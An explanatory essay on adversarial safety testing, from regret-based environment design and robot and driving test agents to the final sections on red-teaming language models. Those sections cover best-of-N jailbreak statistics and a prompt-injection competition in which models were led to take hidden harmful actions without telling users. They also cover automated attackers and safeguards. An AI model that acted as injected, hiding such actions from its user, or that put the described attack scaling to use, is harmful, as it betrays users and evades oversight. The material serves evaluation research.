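Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, rewarded the program for the learner's *regret* instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a task and the learner's actual score. The best possible score is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, called the antagonist, and uses its score instead:

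regret ≈ antagonist's score − learner's score.

Both agents attempt each task several times, and the formula uses the antagonist's best score and the learner's average. If the goal is walled off, both agents score zero, so the program gets no reward. The antagonist is also rewarded for regret, so it benefits from doing well on tasks where the learner does badly.

The reward can also favour easier tasks. Suppose agents score more for reaching the goal quickly. The antagonist scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, while the learner fails in both. Regret is higher in the short maze, so the program earns the most reward from the easiest task that the antagonist can do and the learner cannot. As the learner masters short mazes, the program has to create harder ones.

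Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in mazes they had not seen before. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against a worst-case adversary and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In another maze, only the PAIRED agents succeeded, in 18% of attempts.

A second experiment is closer to a safety test. An adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and the maximum force rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the worst-case adversary reduced the robot's score to zero, and it stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary could apply the same force, but the robot kept scoring because the adversary got no reward for making the task impossible.

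PAIRED depends on a capable antagonist, because if neither agent can do a task, the estimated regret is zero even if a better agent could do it. In the aircraft tests, by contrast, neither system changed during the search.

### Why estimates of regret can mislead

Many later training methods estimate regret from the learner's own results instead of using an antagonist. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the learner's best score so far on a task and subtracts the score it predicts. Another, positive value loss, averages how much better the learner does than it predicted, counting any shortfall as zero.

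*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both estimates on a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles. It used 2,500 layouts, divided equally among ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo tended to rise slightly with the robot's success rate, although regret should fall. Positive value loss was so noisy that it often ranked layouts the robot had already mastered alongside useful ones. Methods meant to find the robot's weaknesses therefore spent much of the training on tasks it could already do.

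Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the robot was bad at predicting its own score. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point to a bias in the estimates. Both estimates tend to be high only if the learner sometimes does well, which is unlikely on the hardest tasks.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing tasks by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate. The same factor makes a pass-or-fail test most informative when the failure probability is near one half. By default, their method tests the learner on 5,000 random tasks and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the learner on an equal mix of these and new random tasks, and repeats the selection after every 50 updates. It outperformed the established methods in all four environments they tried. *Dreaming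 in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used their score.

The group also checked whether regret itself was the problem. They allowed only solvable layouts and chose those with the lowest success rates, which comes close to choosing by true regret. The resulting robots did as well as robots trained on layouts chosen for learnability. When they also allowed unsolvable layouts, the same rule selected many of those, and the robots did poorly. Regret is therefore a good goal if the tester knows which tasks are possible.

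A safety tester could use learnability without a comparison system, but learnability gives the highest score to a scenario that a design fails half the time purely by chance. It also gives zero to a scenario that the design always fails, even if another design would always survive. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this second problem for difficult tasks that are still feasible. If the tester instead measured regret against a comparison system that always survives, a scenario that the design always fails would get the highest possible score.

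Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to random mazes, only a few of which required the learner to use them. Learners trained by learnability did poorly in test mazes that required the key. The group's own estimate, which measures how far the learner fell short of the best score it had predicted along the way, produced better learners. But it also gives a score of zero to any maze the learner has never solved, because the maze might be impossible.

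### Testing a finished agent against weaker ones

The comparison system does not have to be better overall. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used regret to test TiZero, a set of learned football players that had trained for 45 days. They compared it with 48 snapshots from its own training and three simple bots. For each of these 51 policies, they divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and searched each cell for the starting position where the policy outperformed TiZero by the most.

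Weaker policies outperformed TiZero in various positions. TiZero was sometimes ineffective near the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and scored own goals. An engineer can learn from such cases because another policy's result shows that a better one is possible.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on true regret, because an ideal player might do better than all 51 policies. But each estimate was an average of only four runs, and the search kept the position with the highest estimate. Some of the largest estimates may be partly due to luck, so a tester should check them with new runs.

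He and colleagues trained their second agent on records from safety tests of the first. This uses far fewer resources than training a rival from scratch, but the second agent learns only from situations that the first has encountered. They also used the results to retrain the first agent. For a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures in the known failure scenarios from 252 to 6. A new search still found 105 failures, so a tester who had rerun only the old scenarios would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

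### Choosing the comparison system

A comparison system can reveal a failure only if it does not fail in the same scenario. Suppose the system under test is controller C, which stops in 14.5 m, and the pedestrian's step-out distance is spread evenly between 0 and 40 m. The table shows which of C's failures earn a reward with each comparison system.

| Comparison system | Step-out distances that earn a reward | Share of runs |
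|---|---|---|
| Controller B, stops in 20.1 m | None | 0% |
| Controller A, stops in 11.2 m | 11.2–14.5 m | 8% |
| Immediate full braking, stops in 9.0 m | 9.0–14.5 m | 14% |

C appears to have no weaknesses when B is the comparison system. An older version is therefore useful for finding new faults, but a tester needs a stronger comparison system to learn how much a design could still improve.

A differential search misses weaknesses that both systems share. ACAS X and TCAS, for example, both had trouble coordinating three aircraft. A differential search would have received no reward for an encounter in which this problem made both systems fail. The single-system search found the problem because its reward did not depend on a comparison system.

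Driving planners can share weaknesses too. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compared two planners in 25 selected scenarios in which another car cut in and braked. The planner that did better in normal traffic lost more of its performance under attack, partly because it often reacted too late. But neither planner tried to steer around the other car, so a search that rewarded only differences between them could miss collisions that steering would have prevented. A tester can reduce this risk by adding a comparison system that works differently and by searching for each design's failures separately.

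The scenarios the search finds also don't show how often a design fails. As with the single-system search, the 28 ACAS X failures among 27,000 paths are not a failure rate. To estimate how often two designs differ in service, a tester needs scenarios chosen without regard to the difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) takes this approach with two language models, looking for differences on 1,000 prompts from real conversations and then checking them on another 500.

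## Checking that a stronger test agent is really stronger

Raising a test agent's setting, such as a push in newtons, a weight in a reward or an amount of training, can make the agent easier for some designs to handle. A tester who plots a failure curve, however, assumes that a higher setting makes the agent harder to survive. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-Based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) asked what it means for one test to be more adversarial than another, and how a tester can check.

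They ask which test finds failures sooner when two tests allow the same starting states and actions but try them in a different order. They ask which test agent is more aggressive when the agents have different actions available or choose between them differently.

### Why no search order is best for every conceivable system

Testers usually start with the actions that look most dangerous, because they expect to find failures sooner. Weng and colleagues present a theorem that this gains nothing on average if the tester knows nothing about the system. They adapted it from the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results about search and learning algorithms. In symbols,

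Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂),

where both sums run over every conceivable system f. A system here is a complete rule for what happens next in each state after each action. T₁ and T₂ are two search orders over the same starting states and actions, m is the number of runs, and g is any list of results, such as "safe, safe, collision". Added up over all systems, the two orders are equally likely to produce any given list.

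Suppose a pedestrian can step out at 5, 10, 15 or 20 m, and a design either stops or hits the pedestrian at each distance. There are 16 possible patterns of results, and 15 of them include at least one collision. Across those 15, a tester needs 1.73 runs on average to find a collision, whether they start with the shortest distance or the longest. Starting with the shortest is quicker for designs that fail only at short distances, and slower by the same amount for designs that fail only at long ones.

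Finding a failure can take many runs when failures are rare. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that if n of N scenarios lead to failure, testing them in any order takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) runs on average to find the first failure. With one failure among 1,000 scenarios, that is about 500 runs.

### The assumption that every system is equally likely

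The theorem gives all 16 of those patterns equal weight, even absurd ones such as a car that stops for a pedestrian at 5 m but hits one at 20 m. With only ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ conceivable systems, and in most of them a car could jump from far away to very close in a single time step.

Suppose the tester knows enough about braking to tell that a design which fails at one distance also fails at every shorter one. That leaves only four patterns with a collision. Starting at 5 m is then better than starting at 20 m, because it finds the collision in the first run every time, whereas starting at 20 m takes 2.5 runs on average.

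According to Igel and Toussaint, the equality holds for a class of equally likely systems exactly when shuffling any system's results among the scenarios always gives a system in the same class. Very few classes meet this condition. Of the 65,535 classes that the 16 patterns can form, only 31 do. A class fails the condition if there is a limit on how much results can differ between neighbouring scenarios. For example, impact speed does not go from zero to its maximum because a pedestrian steps out 1 cm closer. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that the original theorem can be a poor guide in practice, where problems have structure.

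Weng and colleagues accept that the assumption can't hold for the cars in their own experiments. A car has limited acceleration, can't move sideways freely, and normally stays still once it has braked to a stop.

The proof also has a gap. It treats the results of different runs as unrelated, but runs that last several steps can share their opening actions. Suppose half of a very large number of states are failures and each run lasts two steps. Two runs from the same starting state with different opening actions find at least one failure 15 times in 16. Two runs with the same opening action do so only 14 times in 16, because they share the result of the first step. Varying the opening action is therefore the better strategy even if every system is equally likely. The theorem holds when no two runs share a step.

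These objections don't refute the weaker claim that a search does well only if it suits the problems it is used on. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing that real problems are not all equally likely doesn't tell anyone which search to use. Uesato and colleagues had good reason to expect their search to suit the controller they were testing, because they had trained it on the failures of earlier versions of that controller. A tester who uses scenarios based on human crashes to test an automated car has less reason to expect a good match, because the car may have different weaknesses from human drivers. Weng and colleagues cite evidence that scenarios dangerous for one system are often harmless for another.

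### Defining aggressiveness by where the design is safe

Weng and colleagues compare agents that behave differently by the sets of starting states from which a design is safe against them. They call a set Φ *ε-almost safe* against an agent if Φ contains no failure states and a run that starts at random inside Φ leaves it with probability at most ε. The run has to stay inside Φ, rather than just avoid failure, because a run that avoids failure could still end in a state from which the agent can cause one.

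Let Φ₁ be the largest such set the tester can find against agent 1, and Φ₂ the largest against agent 2. Agent 1 is more aggressive if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂,

which means that Φ₁ is smaller than Φ₂ and lies entirely inside it. A design that is safe from some starting state against the more aggressive agent is then also safe from there against the other one, apart from the small probability ε.

A test agent that causes more failures is not necessarily stronger. Suppose agent 1 defeats a design from 40 of 100 starting states and agent 2 defeats it from 16. If all 16 are among the 40, agent 1 is more aggressive. If 7 of the 16 are not, neither agent is more aggressive than the other, and a design repaired to survive everything agent 1 does could still fail against agent 2.

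### How many runs the comparison takes

Finding both sets takes many runs, so Weng and colleagues devised a shorter method. The tester finds the safe set of only the agent that is supposed to be more aggressive, and then runs the other agent from random starting states inside that set. The number of runs is

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

If the true probability of leaving the set is above ε, the chance that N independent runs all stay inside is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The tester chooses N so that (1 − ε)ᴺ is at most β, which requires N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, this gives N ≥ 916.4, so the tester needs 917 runs. If all of them stay inside the set, the tester can say with 99.99% confidence that the probability of leaving is at most 1%. For 95% confidence, 299 runs would be enough.

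The runs can have several outcomes:

- If a run ends in a failure, the tester rejects the claim, because the supposedly weaker agent has found a failure that the other one missed.
- If every run stays inside the set, the tester accepts the claim.
- If some runs leave the set without a failure, the tester still accepts the claim as long as the extra states they reached account for less than ε of the total probability.
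- If the extra states account for more than that, the tester has to find the other agent's safe set too and compare the two.

In a test on a simulated walking robot, the method needed 917 runs, compared with 3,061 to find the second set. With ε = 0.001, it needed 9,206 runs instead of 18,482.

The word "almost" in the definition matters when the tester mixes several designs. Weng and colleagues picked one of two designs at random for each run, so the mixture could meet a 1% limit even if the figure for one design was 2%. With ten designs, the figure for one could be 10%. A tester who wants an assurance about each design therefore has to test each one separately.

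The confidence level also assumes that the tester chose the set before the runs. When Weng and colleagues search for a safe set, they remove states after each failure and restart the count, so an unsafe set has several chances to pass by luck. A strict β keeps this risk small. After 100 restarts, the total chance of a false pass is about 1% if β is 0.0001, but it could be very high if β is 0.05. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) describes a related problem with tests that stop once the margin of error is small enough relative to the estimate. Repeating such a test can give different risk estimates after very different numbers of runs, even though each repeat meets the same threshold.

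The number of quantities that describe a starting state also limits the method. The method divides each quantity into intervals and tests representative points, so it can miss small dangerous regions between them. With ten intervals per quantity, four quantities give 10,000 combinations and eight give 100 million. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use coarse intervals to reduce the number of combinations.

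### Pushing a walking robot

Cassie, a two-legged robot, had to keep walking forward at 0.4 m/s. The test agent pushed its torso for one second in every two, for up to 10 s, with a force of up to 40 N forwards or backwards and up to 20 N sideways. Weng and colleagues tested two controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a controller and favours those that work.

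The reinforcement learning controller was more vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, especially when the robot was walking slowly or backwards, while the other controller was weaker against pushes from the front. A search that begins with pushes from behind would find failures faster in the reinforcement learning controller than in the other, so neither starting direction is better for both.

A smaller force was also sometimes more dangerous than a larger one. In one case, the robot was moving at about 0.2 m/s and slowing down, with no push from the front or back. The reinforcement learning controller kept it upright against a sideways push of 20 N but let it fall at 10 N, so a tester who had tried only 20 N would have missed the failure. Weng and colleagues note that a controller may respond less stiffly to a small force than to a large one. They describe such reversals as rare in these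 two controllers, so this case doesn't show that force is usually a poor measure of strength.

They also compared two agents that could push with different ranges of force. The one that caused more falls, 17% against 10% in 1,000 runs, was also at least as aggressive by their definition, so the failure rate would have been a good guide to aggressiveness in that experiment.

### Five agents driving the car ahead

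The failure rate was a worse guide in their driving experiment. The system under test followed another car on a straight three-lane road, and a failure was a collision with the back of that car. One design could only brake, and the other could also change lanes. The test agent drove the car ahead in one of five ways:

- The steady agent kept its lane and speed.
- The braking agent kept its lane and braked to a stop.
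- The scripted agent braked if it started in the tested car's lane. Otherwise it moved alongside that lane, waited until a collision would be less than 2 s away, cut in and braked.
- The predictive agent forecast the tested car's path and steered towards it, changing lanes repeatedly if necessary.
- The learned agent was a neural network, which the group had trained with an evolution strategy to cause collisions and stay close.

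The agents that could cut in were not allowed to do so with a gap of 2 m or less. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (2022), gives these failure rates over 1,000 random starting states:

| Test agent | Brake-only design | Lane-changing design |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Braking | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Scripted | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Predictive | 21.3% | 22.0% |
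| Learned | 41.0% | 40.7% |

The learned agent is clearly the strongest by failure rate, but in one scenario it failed to cause a collision and the scripted agent succeeded. The tested car was travelling at 5 m/s, and the agent started 10 m ahead in the next lane at 20 m/s. The learned agent cut in and braked too early, and the lane-changing design stopped safely behind it. The scripted agent stayed in its own lane longer and caused a collision when it cut in.

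This was not an isolated case. The table shows the share of all starting states that were unsafe against only one of two agents.

| Agents compared | Design | Unsafe only against the first | Unsafe only against the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, scripted | Brake-only | 29.2% | 6.0% |
| Learned, scripted | Lane-changing | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| Learned, predictive | Brake-only | 25.2% | 5.3% |
| Learned, predictive | Lane-changing | 24.5% | 5.8% |
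| Predictive, scripted | Brake-only | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Predictive, scripted | Lane-changing | 11.6% | 6.0% |

None of these three agents is more aggressive than another by the definition, because each finds dangerous starting states that the others miss. The simpler agents do fall into order. For both designs, the braking agent is more aggressive than the steady one, and the scripted and predictive agents are more aggressive than the braking one. (The paper prints some of the subset signs the wrong way round, but its measured differences support this order.)

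Using more than one agent therefore exposes more unsafe starting states. Based on the published overlaps, about 41% of starting states were unsafe for the lane-changing design against the learned agent. Adding the states that were unsafe against the scripted agent raises the share to about 48%. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since the starting states included high speeds with very little distance to the car ahead. Weng and colleagues did not replay the failures with a reference driver to check whether they were avoidable.

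The agent that caused the highest failure rate also didn't help in choosing between the two designs, whose failure rates against it differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Only the braking agent showed a clear difference, with failure rates of 9.0% and 5.1%. If the designs were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments. This is probably because a car that can change lanes can drive around the braking agent, but the predictive and learned agents can follow the car into the next lane.

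### Does a design that passes at high strength also pass at lower strength?

A tester can check that a stronger agent is really stronger by running the same starting states at several strengths and counting reversals, in which the design survives a stronger setting but fails at a weaker one. In a simulator with no randomness, a single reversal proves that the strength scale is not reliable for that design. If the simulator is random, the tester should rerun each reversal with many random seeds, since some will be due to chance.

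Ordinary physics can cause reversals. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead of a car with controller B and keeps moving instead of standing still, and must cross a 3 m strip to be clear of the car. The car reaches the pedestrian's path after 1.8 s. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian needs 2.1 s to cross, so the car hits them. At 3 m/s, they are clear after 1.0 s. A tester who treated a faster pedestrian as a stronger agent would rank the two in the wrong order in this scenario.

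The tester can often solve the problem by treating the strength as an upper limit, so that an agent set to 20 N can also push at 10 N, although a trained agent may overlook the smaller force. A simpler rule is to count a design as surviving a given strength only if it has also survived all the lower levels tested. Both solutions require extra runs, because the tester can no longer skip the lower levels after a pass at the highest.

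### Does the order of the test agents hold for other designs?

The five driving agents ranked in the same order by failure rate for both designs. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because both designs used the same formula for following the car ahead. The two walking controllers had less in common, and the more dangerous direction of push differed between them. A tester who used only one controller to rank a set of pushes from mild to severe might have got the wrong ranking for the other.

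A tester can check the agents' order of strength by running each one against at least two designs that work differently, such as a rule-based planner and a learned one, from the same starting states. The tester should first compare failure rates, then look for starting states where the supposedly weaker agent causes a failure and the stronger one does not. If there are many such states, or if the order changes between designs, the agents do not form a single scale of strength. The tester then has to report a separate result for each agent, because a statement like "survives up to level 4" would be misleading.

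### Is the design robust, or is the test agent badly trained?

A trained agent can fail to cause a collision because the design is good or because the agent has not learned enough, and the results look the same either way. In Wachi's driving experiment, a design that rarely failed against an agent with basic training failed in most runs once the agent was better trained. A tester who had stopped after the basic training might have called the design robust.

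He and colleagues recognise this risk in their own method, which compares an agent with a second one trained on its test records. If the safety tests rarely covered some situations, the second agent may be undertrained there and fail to outperform the first, even where the first performs poorly. To reduce the risk, they used a safety tester that seeks out unfamiliar situations and repeated each experiment five times.

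Several checks can help a tester tell a robust design from a weak agent:

- Add a known fault to the design, such as a longer reaction time, and train an agent against it in the same way. If the agent misses the fault, a pass against such an agent means little.
- Train several agents with different random seeds. If their failure rates differ widely, at least some of them have learned badly.
- Continue training and see whether the failure rate is still rising.
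- Run a scripted agent and a random one from the same starting states. Every failure that only they cause is one that the trained agent missed.
- Try agents trained against other designs. If one of them does better than the agent trained for this design, the training went wrong.

The scripted agent is especially useful because it needs few resources. In the driving experiment, it showed that the learned agent had missed collisions in 6% to 7% of starting states. None of these checks can prove that a design has no weaknesses, but a pass is more convincing if several kinds of agent have failed to find any.

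### One test agent for all designs, or one for each

Once the tester has a competent agent, they can use it against every design or train a new one against each. Using a single agent gives every design the same opponent and avoids retraining. Qin and colleagues trained agents for reuse in this way, and argue that these agents are better than traditional searches because they still work on designs and surroundings that differ from the original.

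Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues at MITRE (2022) take the opposite view in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, a paper on deliberate attacks on automated cars. They argue that a tester can judge a protection only by actively trying to break it. A fixed set of tests may favour one protection over another even though an attacker could more easily find new tests that defeat the favoured one. They therefore propose scoring a protection by how difficult it is for an adversary to find an attack that works.

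The experiment used stop signs with a printed pattern that can prevent a camera system from recognising them. The simulated attacker could change the strength of the pattern, the height of the sign and its tilt in three directions. One protection compared the outputs of two object detectors with the car's GPS position and a map of stop signs, and alerted the driver if it detected a possible attack. The other never alerted the driver and so gave no protection.

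The working protection and the useless one got similar scores on some of the altered signs. In a fixed test set of only those signs, the working protection would have looked no better than the useless one. Molina-Markham and colleagues then searched for an attack on the working protection, choosing each new sign based on earlier results. In 150 attempts, they found none that made the car behave unsafely. The simulations took over ten days.

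This experiment shows that a badly chosen fixed set can be uninformative, but not that every fixed set is, because other signs in the same experiment did reveal a difference between the two protections. The failed search also shows only that the protection resisted 150 attempts by this search method, so it is still unclear whether the agent was good enough. A trial with a real car ranked three signs in the same order as the simulation, though this would happen by chance one time in six.

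The CRASH study by Kulkarni and colleagues provides stronger evidence. After they retrained a planner, it crashed less than half as often, but retraining the agent too cancelled the gain. A tester who kept the old agent would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Testers can make the same mistake if developers know which fixed agent a test uses and tune their designs to it.

Part of the disagreement is about who the opponent is. A security test needs an agent trained against the design, because attackers adapt to the system. Once they find an attack that works, they can repeat it, so it is no longer a rare event. Ordinary drivers do not study a car's software for weak points, so a fixed set of agents that represents how people drive is a reasonable opponent for testing in ordinary traffic.

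A tester can also combine the two approaches by training one agent against each design and then running every agent against every design. Every agent is trained with the same method, limits and number of training runs. The table shows invented results for two designs, G and H. The last column gives the share of starting states from which at least one agent defeats the design.

| | Agent trained against G | Agent trained against H | Either agent |
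|---|---|---|---|
| Design G fails | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| Design H fails | 12% | 35% | 40% |

Design H looks more than three times as safe as design G when both are tested only with the agent trained against G, but less safe than G when both are tested only with the agent trained against H. The last column is a fairer comparison because both designs faced the same two agents, and it includes failures that each design's own agent missed. The tester can also use the table to check the training. If the agent trained against H had defeated G more often than G's own agent did, the tester would have reason to train G's agent again.

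When a third design arrives, the tester trains an agent against it and adds that agent to the set. The tester then has to run G and H against the new agent too, because their old scores came from a weaker set of opponents.

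## Measuring strength as effort when testing language models

A tester can measure the strength of an adversarial pedestrian by how many metres ahead of the car they step out, and the strength of a push in newtons, but hostile text has no comparable unit. Physical limits don't rule out any messages, because anyone can type any sentence. Requiring that the system under test always has a way to avoid failure rules out a pedestrian who steps out 2 m ahead of a moving car, but it rules out very few hostile messages, because a model can almost always decline.

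A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so testers also check how it handles harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results for both harmful and harmless requests. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the model responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In Anthropic's consumer app, it responded safely to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

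In place of physical limits, testers limit the effort an attacker may spend. Effort has several parts:

| Part of the budget | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One per request | Thousands per request |
| Computing cost | A short run of a small program | A long run of a large model |
| Expert time | Minutes | Days |
| Knowledge of the system | What any user can see | The full conversation and the exact action needed |
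| Adaptation | Sends attacks prepared in advance | Revises the attack after each reply |

These parts of effort do not trade off at a fixed rate. A skilled person may need ten attempts where a simple program needs 10,000, so a result holds only for the combination the tester used.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

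1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For two models that fail 1% and 5% of attempts, this gives:

| Attempts | Model that fails 1% | Model that fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The gap between the two models is widest near 40 attempts, at 54 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts, the attacker breaks both models, so the test no longer distinguishes them. The number of attempts therefore works as a strength setting, and each column is a failure curve.

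By the earlier formula for comparing two designs, a tester needs about 280 single attempts per model, or about nine series of 40 attempts, to tell these two models apart. Nine series can use up to 360 attempts, so the longer series have little advantage. If attempts were independent, a tester could measure the success rate of single attempts and calculate everything else from it.

### Why real attempts are not independent

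Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. Suppose a test has ten harmful requests, and the model complies with one of them half the time but never complies with the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, but after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on only one of the ten. If every request had a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, the attacker would have succeeded on about 99% of them.

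Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, α and β. Each request has its own success probability, drawn from that distribution. The expected share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

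U(N) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N, this is close to a constant times N^(−α), so a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by about 10^(−α). A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, and the attacker's progress is slow.

The group ran a simulation with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average success rate of 9.1%. The table compares the share of requests broken with the share expected if attempts were independent.

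| Attempts per request | Same 9.1% chance for every request | Chances that vary between requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

The method used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted values apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge.

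The group found that α is usually below 1 for common attacks. When it is, the average number of attempts before the first success is infinite, because the hardest requests dominate the average. A tester should report the share of requests broken within a stated number of attempts, or the median number of attempts. In the example above, the attack succeeds on half of the requests within 18 attempts.

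The ranking of attack methods can also change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, one method succeeded less often than another with a single attempt but more often with 15. A tester who chose between them by single-attempt success rate would have picked the weaker one for a longer test.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Human attackers add another kind of dependence, because they learn from earlier attempts and from each other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action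 and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

The competitors knew more than most real attackers. They saw the conversation up to the attack, knew exactly which action the model had to take, and could try again after seeing its response. The group therefore treats the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, which gave the model only one turn. The rates are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use.

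Competitors broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% of attempts, and at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted. They broke Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, and in 13 of the scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. With an independent 0.5% chance of success on each attempt, they would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. Its weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios, although competitors also spread their attempts unevenly.

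Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts against every model. Against several models they rose faster for a while, perhaps because someone had found an approach that others could reuse. The group also identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models. Four of these families each came from a single person, so the competition might have produced noticeably different results without those four people.

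An attack's strength also depends on which model it beat. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who used only attacks that had beaten weak models could therefore give several robust models a perfect score and be unable to tell which is most robust.

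### Where current models separate

Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competition, has repeated it several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Gray Swan also selected 1,804 attacks from these competitions for a fixed benchmark, and Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
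|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most robust model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The benchmark separates these models well, but the figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successes in 7,124 runs. Conditions also differed between developers, because Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than one the contestants never saw.

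The results differ with a more powerful attacker. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. All the models below used thinking, so they reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Older attacker: attempts that succeeded | Older attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
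|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |

With the older attacker, the number of scenarios broken separates Sonnet 5 from the rest. With the stronger attacker, that number is close to its maximum, but the share of successful attempts still ranges from 19% to 91%. The number of scenarios broken can also barely change when a single model improves. When Anthropic added a detector that checks incoming material for hostile instructions, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 57% to 13% of attempts, while the number of scenarios broken fell only from 38 to 36.

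These attempts were not independent either. At a constant 9.26% success rate per attempt, the older attacker would almost certainly have broken Fable 5.1 in all 40 scenarios, but it broke 31. If the success rate instead varies across scenarios according to a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which has nearly the same average, the expected number is 32.

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and worse against the stronger one, partly because Fable 5.1 did not answer most of the requests. A safety classifier passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of all requests in the first test and about 64% in the second. In both tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was answered by the older model. The results therefore measure the product that users get and are only weak evidence about the new model. Fable 5.1 had no failures in the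 2,826 answers it gave directly, but this can't be fairly compared with other models' results because the classifier had decided which requests reached it.

The target model's settings also affect the attacker's success rate. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking and 40% without it. In earlier system cards, Gray Swan labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models were using it, an error it has since corrected.

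The kind of task can change the result even more. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 79%.

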